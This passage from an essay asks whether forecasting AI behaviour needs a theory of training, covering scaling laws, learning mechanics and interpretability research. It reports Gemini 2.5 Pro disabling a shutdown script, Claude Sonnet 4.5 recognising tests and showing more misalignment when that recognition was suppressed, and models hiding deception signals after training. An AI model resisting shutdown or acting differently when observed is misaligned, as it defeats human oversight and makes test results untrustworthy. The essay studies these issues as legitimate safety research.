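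Blank and colleagues reported that plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes, didn't transfer traits in their language models. Tang and colleagues later transferred traits with it in a small model, while training all the weights and using a much higher learning rate. So neither LoRA nor a more sophisticated optimizer is essential. The theorem gives the direction of a small step, and the optimizer, the learning rate and the use of LoRA affect whether many such steps add up to a noticeable change.

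### What each forecast requires

Alignment forecasting needs a readable dataset, a named failure mode and the results of many earlier fine-tuning runs. It doesn't need the target model's weights, so it also works for commercial models. It gives a probability fitted to past results, and nobody knows how accurate that probability would be for a much stronger model or a very different kind of data. It would probably miss a trait hidden in a dataset of numbers, because the model that reads the dataset would detect nothing suspicious.

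Persona vectors measure how the target model itself represents the data, which the four signals largely leave out. Using them requires access to the target's activations and a description of the trait, so they can flag only traits that someone thought to look for.

Using the theorem requires knowing whether the teacher that produced the data had an unwanted trait and whether it started from the same weights as the student. It doesn't require the data itself or any earlier fine-tuning results. Given those two facts, the theorem applies to networks of any size and to traits that nobody has named. It doesn't predict how strong the trait will be, and it wouldn't have predicted the insecure-code result, in which the harmful lesson was in the code itself.

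All three approaches concern models that learn from example outputs. In reinforcement learning, the training data include the model's own attempts, which don't exist before training begins, so a forecaster would have to predict both what the model will try and what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

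## Does good forecasting require a theory of how structure arises?

Forecasting the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet requires a rule that takes as input whatever will change in the new model. Scaling laws and the forecaster in the alignment benchmark are rules of this kind, but a map of one finished network is not. Researchers fitted both rules to past results instead of deriving them, so forecasting doesn't strictly require a derivation, though this leaves open what a derivation would add.

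### What a derivation adds

A developer who changes the training text may have to refit the exponents of a scaling law. A theory that calculated the exponents from the text would give the new values before any training. Simon and colleagues list this calculation as an open problem in the field because no method can yet do it robustly in realistic settings.

A rule about batch size is a small case in which a derivation already works. In practice, gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of $B$ examples at each step, so every step contains some noise. Over $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the movement along the true slope is proportional to $\eta T$, and the variance of the accumulated noise is proportional to $\eta^2T/B$. Doubling the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves both unchanged:

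$$(2\eta)\cdot\frac{T}{2} = \eta T,\qquad \frac{(2\eta)^2\,(T/2)}{2B} = \frac{\eta^2T}{B}$$

A developer who doubles the batch size can therefore expect nearly the same path through training in half the steps. For optimizers such as Adam, a related argument gives a different rule: the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. The argument also assumes that each step is small, so the rule will probably fail when steps are large. Someone who had found the rule by trial and error would need more trials to discover this limit or the rule for Adam.

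A derivation helps forecasting only if it starts from the right inputs. Until about 2016, theorists mostly tried to prove that networks generalize because the functions they learn are simple in some sense. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary image classifiers on random labels. As *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) recounts, one network learned 95% of the random labels it was given for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With correct labels, the same kind of network generalizes well. A theory based only on the architecture and the training procedure must make the same prediction in both cases, so it can't predict which network will generalize.

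### The learning mechanics program

Simon and colleagues make the fullest case for deriving a network's properties from its training. They call their proposed theory learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that study motion. It would predict averages and other coarse statistics without following every weight. They want it to start from first principles, to cover training, internal representations and performance together, and to make quantitative claims that simple experiments can check. They also want theorists to state where it fails.

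They are optimistic partly because nothing about training is hidden. It is hard to understand because it is complex. *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic commentary, notes that deep learning researchers already have the general law but lack the useful special cases, whereas physicists have usually found special cases first and the general law later.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary. Learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology, and they hope interpretability will connect the two.

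A theory of training could show interpretability researchers when each of their common assumptions holds. They often assume that features are directions, that a circuit occupies only some of a network's components, that few features matter for any one input, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. Interpretability research also gives theorists specific findings to explain, such as the waves in networks that do modular addition and the circle in which language models represent the months.

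*Quick Paper Review* (2026), however, argues that theorists have mainly used learning mechanics to explain phenomena that were already known. The main exception is rules such as μP for scaling the learning rate and similar settings, and even those can come from experiments or toy models. The review also objects that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one.

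In reply to such doubts, Simon and colleagues argue that "local theories" of parts of the process are useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. This is a good answer about engineering, but it doesn't address the objection about particular networks. The small transformers trained on brackets could learn different rules depending on their random seeds, even with the same settings. A theory of the average run could at best give the probability of each rule. Someone would still have to examine the trained network to find out which rule it had learned.

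### Traces that predict without causing

Li and colleagues, who trained those transformers, think a predictor need not be a cause. They defend a version of instrumentalism, the view that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations. Realists, by contrast, believe that the entities in a successful theory, such as quarks, really exist. Li and colleagues accept "hierarchical structure" as part of their theory of a network if the structure leaves traces, such as attention patterns, that predict what the network will do. They would like AI models to come with stated tolerances, the way well-understood instruments do, so that users know where the models may fail.

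Other sciences also use correlations in this way. Geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without knowing every step in between. Interventions can mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a gene that suppresses tumors, and experimenters may then unintentionally select cells with a defective p53 response. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect that isolating a mechanism will be easier in a neural network.

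I find no fault with this as a standard for predicting models like the ones already studied.

 

The link between a trace and the behavior can break. Suppose a developer finds an internal signal that accompanies deception, then trains the model until the signal disappears. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now deceive without producing the signal. The earlier correlation can't show which happened, because the training may have broken it. Li and colleagues also needed a large population of models to find their correlations, while a company may train only one frontier model at a time. A theory of how the trace arises would help most here, by identifying which changes would make it unreliable.

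### The complexity objection

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems can rarely be explained from their smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't track individual air molecules, and few psychologists explain decisions neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take less than a kilobyte. If such an explanation were accurate, a far simpler model could probably do the same job. Shortening an explanation also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

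People who say good forecasting requires a theory of how structure arises think past results support them. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components no longer performed as well, so other parts of the model were probably involved too.

The size of neural networks is a strong argument against explaining them completely, but a forecast seldom needs a complete explanation. A scaling law with five fitted numbers leaves out nearly everything about a network and still predicts its loss. The argument is also weaker against learning mechanics than against reverse-engineering circuits, because Simon and colleagues want coarse statistics too. Even weather forecasting depends partly on lower-level physics. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but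 many of their models solve equations for moving air that physicists can derive from the behavior of molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. These patterns may well be a better level for studying behavior, but the approach is still descriptive, so a researcher who finds a pattern for honesty in one model has to check whether it persists after further training.

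### Explanations that arrive late

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) more directly challenges the use of interpretability for forecasting. Segerie argues that researchers usually discover a phenomenon by observing behavior and look inside the network afterwards, as they did with grokking. With induction heads, the sudden improvement was visible in the loss and in a simple copying test, and looking inside showed only that it coincided with the heads forming. Segerie asked whether there were any counterexamples.

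There are now a few examples, including Varma's prediction of ungrokking, Gurnee's disruption of line breaking and Li's predictions from attention patterns. None of these involved dangerous behavior. Emergent misalignment did, but the explanations came after the result, which fits Segerie's complaint well.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly describes most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs as "post-hoc stories". It calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted those failures.

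Descriptions of finished networks can still help people build new models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. But knowing which ability a new design should have is easier than forecasting what else the new model will do.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

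By late 2025, interpretability researchers openly disagreed about what to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods first.

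A failed forecast was part of the reason. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data because their inputs were easier to interpret, but they mostly didn't. The prediction was reasonable, but the description of the features didn't guarantee that they would stay informative when the data changed.

In another case, a psychological explanation correctly implied how a model would respond to a new prompt, without any analysis of its internals or theory of its training. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

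A model's internals were more useful when its behavior was misleading. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The direction came from the finished model, so description succeeded here at measuring an existing model, but it did not forecast the behavior of a future one.

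Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that people who fix software by switching settings until it works can't tell when it will break again, but if they understood why the fix worked, they would have a better idea of which changes would undo it. Gao expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will carry over.

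Gao points to progress in explaining model behavior with smaller circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it had to train special models with sparse connections to do so. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

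*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) includes a dispute over how complete an explanation has to be. One can measure completeness by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and checking how much performance remains. The sceptics pointed out that on this scale, GPT-2 Small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance. An explanation that recovers 90% of the performance might therefore cover only what harmless older models could do. One sceptic estimated that explanations of large models would need to recover about 99%. The defender thought that the important differences between models might be concentrated in a few places, so a partial explanation could be enough. This seems plausible, but it helps a forecaster only if someone can identify those places beforehand.

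Even a complete circuit diagram wouldn't show how fine-tuning would change the circuits. Gao hopes that researchers who fully understand small models will find patterns that recur in larger ones. Their knowledge would then apply more generally, but they still wouldn't have derived it from how training works.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises the opposite worry about Nanda's approach, that if researchers judge interpretability by task scores, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. Scoring well and understanding conflict less in forecasting than this suggests, because predicting an unseen result has a clear score and also tests whether somebody understands the model. Nanda explicitly accepts such predictions as a measure of progress.

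### From eigenmodes to deception

The precise theories share almost no terms with the theories about behavior. For example, the equations for eigenmodes have no term for deception, and the persona account covers deception but gives no rates.

Forecasting average loss more precisely won't close this gap. Suppose that honesty affects one token in 100,000, and that a large change in a model's honesty changes the loss on those tokens by 1 nat. The average loss then changes by only 0.00001. A forecast that is within 0.2% of a loss of 2 can be off by 0.004, which is 400 times that change. The forecast could therefore be excellent by the usual standard and contain no information about whether the model is honest.

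Lists of individual features won't close this gap either. Segerie points out that dangerous abilities such as hacking belong to the whole system and may depend on many features that are harmless on their own.

One equation does connect weights to conduct. Let $f$ be the log-odds that a model gives a deceptive answer to some question instead of an honest one. A small training step on an example with loss $\ell$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell$, and therefore changes $f$ by about

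$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla\ell$$

If the weight changes that reduce the loss on the example also favor the deceptive answer, $f$ rises. In lazy learning, each output's gradient stays nearly constant, so theorists can add up the effects of many steps. Fine-tuning may be close to lazy, so this approximation may be of some use for language models.

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. In an invented example, a model gives the deceptive answer 1% of the time, or at log-odds of −4.6. The rate rises to 2.7% if fine-tuning raises the log-odds by 1, and to 17% if it raises them by 3.

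Anyone with the weights can calculate the dot product for a chosen question and answer. Nadaf's forecast from the first step of fine-tuning used much the same idea, with mixed results. Even a perfect calculation would measure only one model. It wouldn't explain why training on insecure code favors malicious advice in that model, or show whether it would in another model.

A theory linking the levels would have to derive the connection between insecure code and malice from the pre-training text. Nobody has identified a statistic for honesty or malice comparable to the word counts that explain the circle of months. In the discussion of *Quick Paper Review*, one commenter notes that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but that it isn't clear how to calculate this from the three tasks' loss functions. Predicting that insecure code is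 related to malice is a harder version of the same problem. *thoughts on learning mechanics* also reports finding no satisfying theory of data so far.

Even with such a statistic, theorists would need to calculate how strongly the pre-trained model represents each kind of character, and how much those representations overlap with the ones that fine-tuning changes. Both quantities would help determine whether the model learns a narrow habit or becomes broadly malicious. Theorists would then need to convert the change in representations into a rate of behavior in particular situations. An error at any step could make the forecast wrong.

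UK AISI suggests looking for a few coarse variables that predict how training will turn out, such as properties of the weight matrices or the agreement between gradients and data. It also asks whether researchers could define a measurable indicator that a model is hiding a goal different from the one it was trained on, and use scaling laws to forecast when that indicator will spike. Such a law would be useful because it would include deception as a variable, even though it wouldn't explain how training produces deception.

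Engineers could measure temperature and pressure in steam engines long before anyone derived those quantities from the motion of molecules. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses steam engines to argue that preventing disasters takes scientific understanding, but the example also shows how much can be measured before a theory exists. Persona vectors are perhaps the closest thing to a thermometer for a model's character, but researchers have to find them again in each new model.
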